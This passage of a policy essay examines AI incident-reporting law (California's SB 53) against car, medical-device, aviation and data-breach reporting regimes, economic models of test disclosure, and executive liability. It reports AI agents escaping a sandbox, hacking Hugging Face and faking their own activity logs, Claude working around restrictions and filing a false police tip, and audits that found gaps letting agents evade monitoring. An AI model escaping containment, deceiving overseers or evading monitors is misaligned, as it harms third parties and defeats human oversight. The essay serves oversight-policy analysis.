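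Officials had trouble getting more information. In early August, 15 states demanded an explanation from OpenAI, according to the Iowa Attorney General's *Attorney General Brenna Bird Leads Coalition Demanding Transparency from OpenAI* (2026). A member of Congress asked for the agents' logs. OpenAI replied by pointing to its blog post, a conference presentation and the reports already published. In a follow-up letter, the Office of Rep. Casar complained that the company had not released the logs.

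The California Attorney General's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026) announced a formal demand for information, which the state served on OpenAI on 29 September. According to the later complaint, OpenAI responded mostly with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders. The state accuses OpenAI of refusing to give details of all the incidents it knows about. No court has ruled on these allegations. Still, the figure of 80 became public because California used its legal powers to demand information and then sued.

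### Why California did not require a report

At a legislative hearing on 10 August, Jonathan Snow of the Governor's Office of Emergency Services said the breach "did not meet the threshold" for reporting under SB 53. The office later told Mission Local that the law was not meant to cover every cybersecurity incident at an AI company. KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* explains that the breach had not done enough harm to count, and that the models had escaped during a safety evaluation.

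SB 53's rule about deception outside tests designed to elicit it arguably supports the opposite reading. OpenAI had designed its test to elicit hacking. It had not asked the agents to deceive OpenAI, yet Mission Local reports that outside investigators found the agents had faked parts of their own activity logs. It is debatable whether this raised the catastrophic risk enough to be reportable. The company makes that judgement first and has an obvious interest in the answer.

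Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, said at the hearing that it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53." An absence of reports could mean that nothing reportable has happened, that companies read the definition narrowly, or that they are breaking the law.

State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, believes his earlier bill, SB 1047, would have covered the breach. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed that bill in 2024. It would also have required annual outside audits, which might have mattered more than a broader definition of an incident. An auditor could have asked about the alerts before the breach, if the audit had examined internal test environments at the right time.

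On 21 August, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, a law it had once opposed. *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI wants the law to cover models still in training or evaluation, and to make developers monitor them for serious incidents. OpenAI would define these as conduct that could get past another organisation's security controls and compromise its confidential information. It also wants stronger cybersecurity requirements throughout a model's development. OpenAI later backed four California bills, including ones on independent safety assessments and standards for AI auditors, according to the Washington Examiner's *OpenAI backs slew of California AI bills while calling for national regulation*.

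OpenAI's definition would cover the attack on Hugging Face but probably not the agents' takeover of Artifactory in June, because the compromised systems belonged to OpenAI. But a report about that takeover would have been more useful, since it could have reached the state before the agents attacked anyone else. Under the current 15-day deadline, a report on the compromise that responders confirmed on 5 July might not have arrived until 20 July, a week after the attack ended. A report on what the internal team saw in late May would have arrived by mid-June.

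### Complaints about missing documents

Outsiders cannot easily tell when a company has left a finding out of a document, but they can notice when it has not published the document. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, has twice accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 in a similarly visible way, by failing to do what it had publicly said it would.

In February 2026 the group alleged that OpenAI had violated the law when it released a coding model, GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI told Fortune (2026) that it was "confident in our compliance with frontier safety laws, including SB 53." Fortune noted that a violation could cost the company millions of dollars in fines and might become the first test of the law.

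The second complaint came in September, after OpenAI released its Astra models. The Midas Project said that OpenAI had not published the risk assessments it had committed to, including one for loss of control (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases*). If the allegation is correct, the missing loss-of-control assessment concerned the same kind of danger that the Hugging Face breach had exposed two months earlier.

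By early December, California had announced no penalty in response to either complaint. That doesn't clear OpenAI, because the Attorney General can choose which cases to bring. The state's November lawsuit accuses OpenAI of failing to follow its own policies, which resembles a breach that SB 53 forbids. But the legal grounds listed on its cover are California's unfair competition and public nuisance laws, both much older than SB 53. The nuisance claim treats unsafe testing as a danger to the public, so it doesn't depend on whether a company had to file a report.

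### Flaws that companies disclosed without being forced

Companies' voluntary disclosures have a better record. Anthropic published its model's 60% score in long conversations about suicide, though it did not have to. In April 2026, one of its researchers challenged an early version of its Mythos model to break out of an isolated system and send a message. KQED reports that the model succeeded and then, without being asked, found a way to reach the wider internet. On 20 July, a day before admitting its part in the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI disclosed that it had paused an unreleased model after it escaped a sandbox and posted to GitHub, a site where programmers share code.

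In the weeks after the breach, Anthropic and Meta also announced that their models had hacked real systems during testing before release. These disclosures were voluntary, but the timing suggests that the breach influenced them. Outsiders cannot tell whether the companies went back through their logs because of what had happened at OpenAI, or already knew and decided that silence had become riskier. In July, before Meta's announcement, KQED noted that only OpenAI and Anthropic had disclosed containment failures, and warned that silence from Google DeepMind, xAI and others did not prove they had none.

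On 9 October, Anthropic reported in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, including some run by US government agencies. In most cases, Claude had worked around a restriction instead of stopping. Anthropic called the impact minimal, but it suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations, which suggests that it did not consider the problem trivial.

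In one of the actions, Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller Anthropic model, submitted a false tip in July to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. The site marked the tip as spam. According to *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip...* (Fortune, 2026), the police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting the incident "unacceptable".

A shorter legal deadline would not necessarily have helped. SB 53's deadline runs from discovery, so it would not have started until someone at Anthropic noticed the tip. The tip also hurt nobody, so it would not have been reportable. A system that promptly alerted Anthropic when a test touched a real website would have been a better remedy for the delay before discovery.

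Anthropic deserves credit for publishing an embarrassing report. The report is also a reason to be careful when comparing companies, because a company that searches its logs and publishes what it finds will look worse than one that does neither.

### What outside assessors found

Developers often let outsiders test a model before release, usually through the kind of interface paying customers use. These tests can show how the model behaves, but not whether employees read the company's alerts. Charnock, Williams and colleagues (2026) argue in *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* that independent evaluators should have access similar to an employee's, including to internal systems, staff and documents. Nuclear plants, banks and meat producers already host inspectors on site.

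METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, carried out the first such assessment in March 2026. One of its staff spent three weeks attacking some of the systems that Anthropic uses to monitor its internal agents, and found several previously unknown vulnerabilities. A rule requiring companies to disclose known flaws would not have revealed these, since Anthropic did not know about them.

The investigation at OpenAI after the Hugging Face breach was more constrained. People from METR and another research group, Redwood Research, worked on site for six days. They could not question the model involved or directly examine relevant infrastructure data. There was so much material that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable. They still established the scale of the incident. According to Mission Local's account of the findings, about 1,200 agents found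 the message board and 700 joined the attack.

OpenAI confined the investigators to activity between 26 June and 13 July, although it had noticed irregular behaviour in May. They also agreed not to examine how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked or how effectively it had investigated and fixed the problem. They could therefore describe in detail what the agents did, but could not judge whether OpenAI had acted properly on what it knew. Nathan Calvin of Encode AI, an advocacy group, praised the work but said it barely touched on the company's organisational failures.

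A later METR assessment, *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (October 2026), describes three weeks of testing by two researchers with deep access to OpenAI's monitoring. They found gaps that could have let an agent avoid detection, and that OpenAI was not monitoring one major kind of training run when the testing began. The second finding differs from the vulnerabilities at Anthropic because somebody at OpenAI presumably already knew which runs the system covered. OpenAI has since said that it monitors all such runs for its most capable models.

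The chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI have promised to host more embedded assessments, and Anthropic has promised a continuing arrangement. Charnock and colleagues want evaluators to publish detailed reports at least every three months and to decide what goes in them. The company could redact only sensitive information. They also want a named senior employee to be accountable for responding to the findings, and serious unresolved problems to go to the board. These would be large improvements on the OpenAI investigation, but for now a company can choose its assessors, set the terms and decline to invite anyone back.

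### Crash reports from automated driving

The United States has required incident reports for one kind of AI system since June 2021, when the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) issued a *Standing General Order* on crashes involving automated driving or advanced driver assistance. Manufacturers and operators had to report a crash if the system was on at any time in the 30 seconds before impact and the crash was serious enough, for example because someone died or an airbag went off. For fully automated vehicles, they also had to report many minor crashes. They had one day to report the most serious crashes until NHTSA extended the deadline to five days in 2025.

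A company did not have to decide whether its software had caused the crash. Under the 30-second rule, a crash also counted if the system had switched off just before impact. Under SB 53, by contrast, a developer has to judge whether an event shows or results from a catastrophic risk before it knows whether the event must be reported.

In June 2022, NHTSA published the first data, which covered about ten months. Companies reported 392 crashes involving driver assistance, including 273 from Tesla and 90 from Honda. They also reported 130 crashes involving fully automated systems, 108 of them with no reported injuries. Before the order, nobody outside the companies could have made even this rough count.

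The figures do not show that Teslas are more dangerous than Hondas. NHTSA warned that it had not adjusted them for the number of vehicles or the distance they had driven. Tesla's cars also send crash data to the company automatically, while some other manufacturers may learn of a crash only if a customer complains. A company that knows more about its own crashes will report more of them. Similarly, an AI developer that monitors its agents closely would have more incidents to report.

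The reports are more useful for spotting patterns. In May 2024, NHTSA began investigating Waymo's robotaxis after 22 reports of collisions and possible traffic violations. Some of the vehicles had hit gates and chains that any attentive driver would have avoided. A year later, Waymo recalled the software in about 1,200 vehicles to deal with such collisions. One collision with a gate is weak evidence of a problem across a fleet, but a regulator that sees a dozen can ask the company whether it has a flaw.

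The order has also shown how reporting can fail. Companies could ask NHTSA to withhold their descriptions of a crash as confidential business information. Tesla often did so, which left the public with a count of crashes but no explanation of them. In 2025 the agency opened an inquiry into why Tesla had submitted many reports months late. Tesla blamed a data collection problem that it said it had fixed. In its reports on a 2023 crash, the robotaxi company Cruise did not mention that its vehicle had dragged an injured pedestrian.

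Even complete and honest crash reports can reveal a flaw only after a crash. The order did not require a company to report that its software had failed to recognise a chain in a simulation, or that an engineer had warned about it. NHTSA could demand such records once it opened an investigation, but by then the vehicles were already on the road.

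## Does a duty to report flaws bring them to light, or lead companies to look less?

If the law makes companies hand over bad test results, some may avoid running the tests. Crashes leave evidence whether or not a company looks for flaws, since a robotaxi that hits a gate leaves a dented car and perhaps a witness. Economists have been modelling the incentive to avoid testing since the early 1980s, mostly with ordinary products in mind, and they disagree about how much it matters.

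### Why silence can give a seller away

Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, used the example of a closed box of apples to show why a seller gains nothing by staying silent. The box can hold anything from 0 to 100 apples, and the seller knows how many are inside and may say nothing, but cannot lie. A seller with three apples could say "at least three" and charge for three, so buyers conclude that a silent seller has an empty box. A seller who says "at least six" must have exactly six, because a seller with seven would have said "at least seven". Every seller ends up revealing the true number, a process economists call unravelling. Paul Milgrom published a similar result in the same year.

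AI developers averaged only 40 out of 100 on the 2025 transparency index, so many of them evidently think that staying silent won't hurt them much. If customers assumed the worst about silent companies, a ban on lying would be enough to make companies disclose their flaws, without a disclosure law. For example, Anthropic published its 60% score for long conversations about suicide, so customers would assume that any developer without a published score had done worse.

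Unravelling depends on buyers knowing that the seller has the answer, being able to check a claim easily afterwards, and noticing when information is missing. Li, Peitz and Zhao (2014), in *Information Disclosure and Consumer Awareness*, modelled a market in which some buyers are unaware that a product might have a bad effect. The more such buyers there are, the less likely the company is to disclose the effect. *Products Liability, Signaling and Disclosure* reaches a similar result when a small fraction of buyers assume that every product is very safe. A hospital choosing a chatbot may well ask for its results on self-harm tests, but a teenager who downloads one probably doesn't know that such tests exist.

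### When buyers cannot tell whether a company has tested

*Quality Testing and Disclosure* (Matthews and Postlewaite, 1985) found that, paradoxically, a seller will avoid testing only if the law makes disclosure mandatory. When disclosure is voluntary, buyers can't tell whether a silent seller hasn't tested or is hiding a bad result. They suspect the latter, so the seller may as well test and publish. When disclosure is mandatory, buyers can believe that a law-abiding seller who says nothing hasn't tested, so they treat the product as average.

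That model treats testing as free. In a made-up example where testing costs money, buyers will pay 100 for a sound product and 40 for a flawed one, and there is a 20% chance of a flaw. An untested product therefore sells for 0.8 × 100 + 0.2 × 40 = 88.

Suppose the company is allowed to hide bad results, and buyers assume that a silent company has not tested. If the test finds no flaw, the company publishes the result and sells the product for 100 instead of 88. If the test finds a flaw, the company says nothing and still gets 88. On average, testing earns the company an extra 0.8 × 12 = 9.6, before the cost of the test.

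If the company must disclose every result, it gets 100 when the product is sound and 40 when it is flawed. That averages 88, the same as without a test. The company gains nothing from the test, so it won't pay for one.

The lost test benefited only the company, so its loss is a weaker argument against mandatory disclosure than it looks. The test didn't improve any product. The company's gain of 9.6 came from its customers, who one time in five paid 88 for a product worth 40, an average loss of 0.2 × 48 = 9.6.

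Suppose the company can repair the flaw for 30. If it has to disclose the flaw, it would rather spend 30 and sell the product for 100 than sell it unrepaired for 40. Its average income after repairs is 0.8 × 100 + 0.2 × 70 = 94, so testing raises its average income by 6. Society gains the same 6, because one time in five a repair that costs 30 adds 60 to the product's value. If the company may hide the flaw, it can make 70 by repairing the product or 88 by keeping quiet, so it keeps quiet and the flaw reaches the customer.

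| | Company may hide bad results | Company must disclose all results |
|---|---|---|
| **Gain from testing if repair is impossible** | 9.6 | 0 |
| **Gain from testing if repair costs 30** | 9.6 | 6 |
| **What the company does with a repairable flaw** | Sells the product for 88 and says nothing | Repairs the product and sells it for 100 |

If a company can repair flaws, it would run a test costing 5 whether or not it had to disclose the result, but it would fix what it found only if disclosure were mandatory. It would run a test costing 8 only if it could hide the result. So the duty reduces testing, but the test it prevents costs more than the 6 that society could gain from it. Shavell (1994), in *Acquisition and Disclosure of Information Prior to Sale*, likewise found that voluntary disclosure gives sellers too much reason to test, and that requiring them to disclose is better.

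Buyers might become more suspicious. If 50 of 100 companies test and hide any flaws, the products sold without a test result include 10 that are known to be flawed and 50 that were never tested, and they are worth 80 on average. Testing becomes more attractive because it now offers an 80% chance of gaining 20, an average gain of 16. But a company that finds a flaw still earns more by staying silent (80) than by repairing it (70). Repair becomes more profitable than silence only when more than three-quarters of companies test.

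The leading developers are widely known to test whether their models can help make biological weapons, so a system card that left out these tests would look suspicious. A developer takes much less risk by saying nothing about a harm that few companies measure.

### What changes in a more realistic market

The example assumes that all buyers value the product equally, know the odds and pay exactly what they expect it to be worth. The test is always right, the repair always works, and the company obeys the law. Any harm falls on the buyer, who cannot sue.

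In *Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks*, Polinsky and Shavell (2012) model buyers who differ in how much they value the product. Testing is then still worth something to a company that must disclose everything it learns, because the company can adjust its price to the results. But the company usually gains less from testing than society does. If demand falls in a straight line as the price rises, its gain is exactly half the social value of the information. It would therefore skip a test that costs 7 and is worth 10 to society, because its own gain would be only 5.

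Voluntary disclosure encourages companies to test more, so they find more good news to publish, but buyers never hear the bad news. Polinsky and Shavell prove that either voluntary or mandatory disclosure can be better overall, but they found no simple rule for when each is. They also assume that the state can at least sometimes find out what a company knows. If a company can safely hide its results, it has less reason to avoid testing, but the public also learns less.

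They also found that liability can matter more than the disclosure rule. Under strict liability, a company pays for the harm however careful it was. Buyers expect full compensation and do not need to know the risk, so mandatory and voluntary disclosure have the same effect. Under a negligence rule, a company that takes proper care does not have to pay, so its reasons to test and disclose are much the same as without liability.

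This matters for AI because many victims are not customers. Hugging Face had not bought the models that broke into its servers. Suppose the flaw in the example also costs outsiders 50. Finding and repairing it is then worth 0.2 × (60 + 50 − 30) = 16 to society, but under mandatory disclosure the company gains only 6, so it won't run a test that costs 10. Voluntary disclosure doesn't help, since the company would gain only 9.6 from testing and would leave the flaw in place. If the company has to pay for all the harm, testing saves it the full 16.

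Full compensation is hard to achieve. A victim may not know which model caused the harm, and money cannot compensate a dead user. People also need information to protect themselves. Polinsky and Shavell give the example of a drug that is safer when taken with meals. Similarly, a parent who knew that a chatbot got worse in long conversations could limit their length.

Many developers also have suspicions before they run a test. In *Disclosure Rules in Contract Law*, Bar-Gill and Porat (2017) imagine a homeowner who suspects there is water under the house and can hire a surveyor before selling. If owners must disclose the survey, those with the worst houses avoid one, hoping buyers will mistake their houses for better ones. Similarly, an AI developer whose last model did badly has the most reason to look for flaws, but also the most to lose from a bad result. Bar-Gill and Porat still find mandatory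 disclosure better in their basic model, but voluntary disclosure can be better in more complicated ones, for example if survey costs vary.

They also consider requiring sellers to disclose a survey only after the sale. This gives owners more reason to investigate, since bad news cannot lower the price. Under a similar rule, AI companies would publish their results shortly after release. That would help less with monthly subscriptions, because customers could cancel after seeing bad results.

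Higher penalties for hiding results may not solve the problem either. Dye (2017) found in *Optimal disclosure decisions when there are penalties for nondisclosure* that raising the damages for withholding information, or the chance of being caught, can lead sellers to disclose less often. One explanation is that buyers who expect compensation will pay a silent seller more for a product.

### Car defects and the GM ignition switch

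Congress passed the TREAD Act in 2000, after a series of deaths linked to Firestone tyres. The rules that followed were supposed to reveal defects early. They require carmakers to send NHTSA quarterly counts of complaints and warranty claims, along with every claim of death or injury and many reports from the field.

A duty to report flaws did not bring them to light at General Motors. In several of the company's small cars, including the Chevrolet Cobalt, the ignition switch could slip out of position if the driver's knee knocked the keys, cutting the engine and disabling the air bags. GM eventually recalled 2.59 million cars, and Bloomberg (2015) reported at least 124 deaths linked to the defect.

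NHTSA had plenty of information. According to the U.S. Department of Transportation Office of Inspector General's *Inadequate Data and Analysis Undermine NHTSA's Efforts* (2015), GM sent the agency about 15,600 field reports and 2,000 reports of death or injury on these cars between 2003 and 2013. Most may not have involved the switch, but some described the problem exactly. In 2005, a GM employee reported that a Cobalt had stalled on a highway when the employee's knee hit the key holder.

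Part of the trouble was how GM classified the reports. NHTSA gave carmakers 24 codes for classifying problems, though a car may have over 15,000 components. GM filed the 2005 report under "Engine and Engine Cooling", a similar one from 2007 under "Electrical", and a service bulletin about the same problem under "Steering". Anyone who searched a single category for a pattern would have missed most of it.

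The clearest warning came from a Wisconsin state trooper, who investigated a fatal Cobalt crash and concluded that the switch had probably disabled the air bags. GM sent NHTSA the trooper's report in 2007 but had coded the crash as involving none of the listed components. Two NHTSA employees reviewed the report, and neither noted the link. CNNMoney's *GM deleted references to engines stalling* (2014) describes a 2007 police report in GM's files that made the same connection. GM's lawyers and engineers working on air bag failures did not learn of it until 2014. If this was the trooper's report, GM sent it to NHTSA years before its own experts knew about it.

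NHTSA was also understaffed. In 2014, one employee screened about 330 consumer complaints a day, in roughly half of his working time, and set aside about 90% of them. The agency could inspect carmakers' records to check their reports but never had, and the director of its defects office told the auditors it relied on the "honor system". Another carmaker left about 1,700 claims of death or injury out of its reports. Some carmakers avoided the word "fire" by writing "strange odor".

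The GM case shows that a regulator can receive thousands of accurate reports and still miss a flaw. The same could happen to a state office that receives quarterly summaries from AI developers and has nobody able to question them. The case doesn't show that the TREAD Act made GM look less for flaws. The Act mostly covers complaints, claims and crashes, which reach a company whether it wants them or not.

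A separate rule requires carmakers to notify NHTSA within five working days of determining that a safety defect exists, which gives them a reason to delay that determination. According to the official summary, *General Motors Agrees to Deferred Prosecution Agreement and a $900 Million Forfeiture*, GM admitted that it failed to disclose its ignition switch defect from spring 2012 to about February 2014. When prosecutors announced the agreement in September 2015, they had charged no individual, though they have pursued managers in other industries. The Juneau Empire's *GM will pay $900M over deadly ignition switch scandal* reports that U.S. Attorney Preet Bharara said the investigation was continuing.

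GM had hired a former prosecutor, Anton Valukas, to find out what went wrong. His team interviewed over 230 people and reviewed more than 41 million documents, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Valukas report on GM's fatal ignition switch flaws*. Valukas concluded that chief executive Mary Barra and other top executives did not learn of the switch problem until December 2013. Laura Christian, whose daughter died in a Cobalt, doubted this, according to MPR News' *Engineer's 'switch from hell' began GM recall woes* (2014).

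### Medical devices and data breaches

American rules on medical devices cover some flaws that have not hurt anyone. A manufacturer generally has 30 days to tell the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) that a device may have contributed to a death or serious injury. It must also report a malfunction that would be likely to contribute to a death or serious injury if it happened again. A similar rule for AI could have covered the agents' takeover of OpenAI's package store.

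The FDA also limits how far a manufacturer can avoid reporting a problem by not looking into it. Once a complaint arrives, the company has to investigate, and its report must include what it could learn by contacting the hospital or by testing the device.

The FDA's system for reporting medical device problems produces over two million reports a year, but they are a poor guide to how often devices fail. Hospitals miss problems or don't pass them on. In 1986, the General Accounting Office found that less than 1% of device problems in hospitals reached the FDA. For years, the agency also let some manufacturers file summaries outside its public database. Kaiser Health News revealed in 2019 that the public database listed 84 injuries or malfunctions involving surgical staplers in 2016, while nearly 10,000 malfunction reports had gone into the hidden one. The FDA ended the programme and released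 the data.

Data-breach laws require companies to tell victims directly. California passed the first in 2002, and by 2018 every US state had one. In 2011, Sasha Romanosky, Rahul Telang and Alessandro Acquisti compared states before and after adoption and estimated that the laws had cut identity theft from breaches by about 6%. The benefit was small, perhaps because many people who receive a notice do nothing.

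Data breach notification laws also give companies a reason to prevent harm. Most exempt encrypted data, so a company that encrypts its files may not have to notify anyone if thieves take them. But as with SB 53, the duty generally starts on discovery, so a company with poor monitoring may never have to report a breach.

The reporting systems for cars, devices and breaches all have missing or unhelpful reports. The economic models concern tests that companies choose not to run, and these systems' records cannot show how many there were. It is therefore plausible that mandatory disclosure would reduce AI testing, but the records neither confirm this nor show how large the reduction would be.

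### Aviation's protection for people who report mistakes

In December 1974, a TWA airliner hit a mountain near Washington, killing all 92 people on board. The crew had misunderstood when they could safely descend. Six weeks earlier, a United crew had made the same mistake and narrowly missed the same mountain. United had warned its own pilots, but no system existed for warning pilots at other airlines.

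The Federal Aviation Administration began collecting confidential safety reports in 1975. Pilots were reluctant to admit mistakes to an agency that could suspend their licences, so NASA took over the system in 1976. NASA removes names and other identifying details before it shares a report. Pilots, air traffic controllers and others have sent in roughly two million reports.

A pilot can avoid a fine or suspension for an unintentional breach of the rules by reporting it within 10 days. The protection does not cover crimes or accidents, and a pilot who has broken the rules in the previous five years cannot use it. The FAA can still find that the pilot broke the rules, and it can act on evidence from other sources.

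This is good evidence that limited immunity can lead people to report mistakes that nobody else would have known about. It cannot show how common those mistakes are, because pilots choose whether to report them. Pilots also have a strong personal interest in safety, since they are on the plane.

For AI, the nearest equivalent would be a system that let individual testers and engineers report a flaw to an outside body, even if their company had decided the flaw was acceptable. Protecting them from punishment would be fairly easy to justify. Protecting the company would be harder to justify, because it might have released the model knowing about the flaw, much as a pilot might deliberately break a rule.

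### What testers write down

GM's employees had learned to be careful about what they wrote. The ABA Journal's *Did 'corporate speak' and PowerPoint lead to complacency at GM?* reports that a 2008 presentation advised them to write "issue, condition, matter" instead of "problem" and "does not perform to design" instead of "defect". Aerossurance's *GM Ignition Switch Debacle* quotes Valukas's finding that some employees took no notes at critical safety meetings because they believed GM's lawyers did not want any. Valukas called this belief an urban myth, but it still left gaps in the record.

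AI testers have similar reasons to worry. In a lawsuit over a suicide, a memo reporting that a chatbot encouraged self-harm in 3 of 100 conversations could be the company's most damaging document. The law firm CMS's *Legal Issues on Red Teaming in Artificial Intelligence* warns that claimants may ask for such records, and that this may discourage companies from keeping them.

Some companies may instead try to keep the records secret through legal privilege. In the United States, attorney-client privilege protects confidential communications made to get legal advice. The related work-product rule protects documents a party prepares because it expects a lawsuit. Neither protects the underlying facts. The company might be able to withhold a lawyer's memo about the chatbot, but it could not make the 3% result privileged just by sending it to the lawyer.

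CMS, which uses Slovenian law as its example, found no court decision on whether privilege covers red-team reports. It thinks a court would probably ask whether the company ran the tests to get legal advice. A company would find that hard to argue for routine tests that engineers need before every release. An American court used similar reasoning after a 2019 breach at Capital One. It ordered the bank to hand over an outside firm's report on the breach because the bank would have needed a similar one for business reasons anyway.

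Such rulings can make lawyers even more careful. Daniel Schwarcz, Josephine Wolff and Daniel Woods interviewed more than 60 people involved in cybersecurity for a study published in 2023. They found that lawyers often told breach investigators to leave out recommendations and sharply restricted who in the company could see the findings. This may help in court, but the engineers who have to fix the problem need that information.

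The same habits would do even more damage in AI testing. An AI flaw shows up as a rate, so engineers need the old transcripts and grades to tell whether a new system prompt has helped. If a tester only tells the safety lead that self-harm responses "could be better", engineers have nothing to compare the new results with.

The EU's duty to document adversarial testing makes it risky to keep no records. American states could require companies to keep the underlying test results for several years, even if they don't have to publish them. Companies could still avoid running a test, but they could not lawfully discard the results of one they had run.

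### Making companies look

Compulsory testing is the obvious remedy, but officials do not know enough about each product to control perfectly how much companies test. Polinsky and Shavell agree that a duty to disclose would clearly be desirable if the government had such control. They point out that American rules require tests of bicycle brakes for a 150-pound rider but not for a heavier one. Mattress makers must test their products against a flame for 30 minutes, but need not check whether the smoke is toxic.

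A fixed list of AI tests would have even bigger gaps, because a test that is useful this year may be too easy for next year's models. Companies may also choose tests that don't tell buyers much. *Test Design*, an economic model of certification, finds that simple pass/fail tests are likely to dominate when sellers choose what to reveal, and that a planner could do better by raising the standard. Regulators could require developers to test for certain harms and report the failure rates, but let them update the methods. Outside evaluators could then check the quality of the tests.

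Another option is to hold companies responsible for what they should have known. A developer that received complaints about self-harm would have to investigate them, much as device makers must. This rule might have applied to OpenAI, which built its test for signs of psychosis or mania only after the August 2025 launch.

Courts would have to decide which tests a reasonable developer would have run, and other companies' system cards could help. If the cards showed that several leading developers had tested how their models handle long conversations about suicide, a rival could hardly claim that nobody would have thought of it. But almost any failure looks easy to predict afterwards, and a small company cannot run every test that Anthropic or OpenAI can afford.

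The EU is about to try a version of this with its revised Product Liability Directive, which covers software and applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. CMS explains that people can claim compensation for death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm and property damage caused by a defective product. A red-team report showing that the company knew of harmful output could help claimants prove that the product was defective.

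A duty to disclose known flaws gives companies a reason not to test, but ignorance is not much of a defence. Under the EU's Product Liability Directive, a company can generally escape liability on the ground that a defect was undiscoverable only if no one could have discovered it with the scientific and technical knowledge of the time, whatever the company itself knew. Developers who don't test may also break the AI Act's separate duty to do so.

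### Safe harbours and information that helps attackers

*Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) warns that a duty to disclose safety tests may deter some developers from testing rigorously. It suggests safe harbours, like those in environmental and financial regulation, that would protect companies from liability arising from their reports.

A narrow safe harbour could stop claimants from using the report itself as evidence, while still letting them sue over an injury and obtain the original test records. American law already has a similar rule, which bars the National Transportation Safety Board's conclusions about an accident from being used as evidence in a suit for damages. A broad safe harbour could protect a company from any claim about a flaw it had reported. That would be a mistake, because the company could report the flaw and keep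 selling the product without fixing it.

Safe harbours could also protect outsiders who test AI systems in good faith. The proposal that Stanford HAI describes would shield them from lawsuits and account bans, and give them a standard form for reporting flaws. Companies would then have less to gain from not looking for flaws, since someone else might find them anyway. The proposal also calls for a central body to track flaws and what developers do about them, partly because models with similar designs or training data can share weaknesses.

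That overlap also makes publication risky, because a method that breaks one model may break others. Even a failure rate alone can help attackers. Suppose a developer's filter against biological weapons fails in 3 of 100 attempts. If each attempt is independent, an attacker who tries 100 times has about a 95% chance of getting through at least once. An attacker who saw the 3% would know to keep trying, and one who saw the successful prompts might not need to. Publishing the chatbot's 3% is less risky, because hardly anyone in distress would use it to attack the system. Families could also use it to decide whether to trust the product.

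Kolt and colleagues would therefore give different people different information. Government officials would receive the most detail. Other developers and independent experts would get safety test results but not commercial secrets about how a company built its model. Some versions could leave out the developer's name. The FRONTIER Act, a bill introduced in Congress in July 2026, also provides for confidential incident reports.

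Developers can also use security as an excuse to withhold information. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) accepts that details of safeguards and stress tests could expose vulnerabilities, but adds that developers may be reluctant to share such results because they reveal weak safety practices. An outsider reading a redacted report can't tell which reason applies. Charnock and colleagues suggest limiting how long developers have to request redactions to outside evaluators' reports.

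Confidentiality still needs an end date. Researchers who find a security vulnerability often give the company about 90 days to fix it before they publish the details. That deadline works less well for AI flaws that nobody knows how to fix, since publishing an attack after 90 days could be as dangerous as publishing it on the first day. But the surgical stapler reports show the harm in keeping everything secret. A regulator could publish the type of flaw, how often it appeared and what users can do about it, and hold back the prompts that trigger it until developers have a working defence. For dangers such as biological weapons, it might also have to hold back how often the flaw appeared.

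## When does the law hold an executive personally responsible for a known flaw?

If a user of the chatbot in the example died, the family could sue the chief executive as well as the company. Limited liability protects shareholders from having to pay the company's debts, but officers remain liable for wrongs they commit themselves. In a wrongful eviction case, New York courts (2019) rejected a man's argument that he could not be liable because he had acted as someone else's agent.

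A court "pierces the corporate veil" when it makes owners pay for what their company did. *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), an order from the U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Florida in a chatbot case, sets out Florida's demanding test. The owner must have controlled the company so completely that it had no independent existence, and must have used it for a fraudulent or improper purpose that injured the claimant. Most large AI companies would easily qualify as independent businesses. But an officer who takes part in a wrongful act can be liable whether or not the court pierces the veil, as a New York ruling on FindLaw confirms.

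These are the main routes to an executive in the United States:

| Route | Who brings the case | Mental state | What the executive could face |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Taking part in a tort** | Injured person or family | Usually negligence | Damages |
| **Involuntary manslaughter** | State prosecutor | Recklessness or gross negligence | Up to 4 years in prison in California |
| **Reckless endangerment** | State prosecutor | Recklessness | Up to 364 days in jail for the basic offence in New York |
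| **Responsible corporate officer doctrine** | Federal prosecutor | None | Up to a year in prison for a first food or drug offence |
| **Securities fraud** | Investors, regulator or federal prosecutor | Intent or recklessness; wilfulness for a crime | Damages, penalties or up to 20 years in prison |
| **False Sarbanes-Oxley certification** | Federal prosecutor | Knowledge or wilfulness | Up to 10 years in prison, or 20 if wilful |
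| **Deceiving consumers** | State attorney general or federal regulator | Varies; often knowledge for money claims | Penalties, refunds or court orders |
| **False statement to the federal government** | Federal prosecutor | Knowledge and wilfulness | Usually up to 5 years in prison |
| **Failure of oversight** | Shareholders, on the company's behalf | Bad faith | Damages paid to the company |

### Approving the launch

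A tort is a civil wrong, such as negligently injuring someone. The family would have to show that the chief executive owed the user a duty of care, failed to take reasonable care and so caused the death. They would also have to connect the executive to the decision. Morris James' *Superior Court Explains When Officer Is Liable For Tort*, about a 2015 Delaware business case, explains that an officer is not liable merely for knowing of a wrong, but can be for encouraging or directing it. In *Bellinzoni v. Seland* (1987), New York's Appellate Division applied the participation rule to a personal injury claim for negligence and ordered a new trial.

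In California, where OpenAI and Anthropic are based, directors can be personally liable if they know, or should know, that a hazard under their control could injure someone, and they negligently fail to act. This rule fits the memo especially well. The state's Supreme Court held this in 1986, when it let a woman sue the directors of her housing association. They had ordered her to disconnect extra outdoor lights during a wave of crime, and an intruder attacked her the same night.

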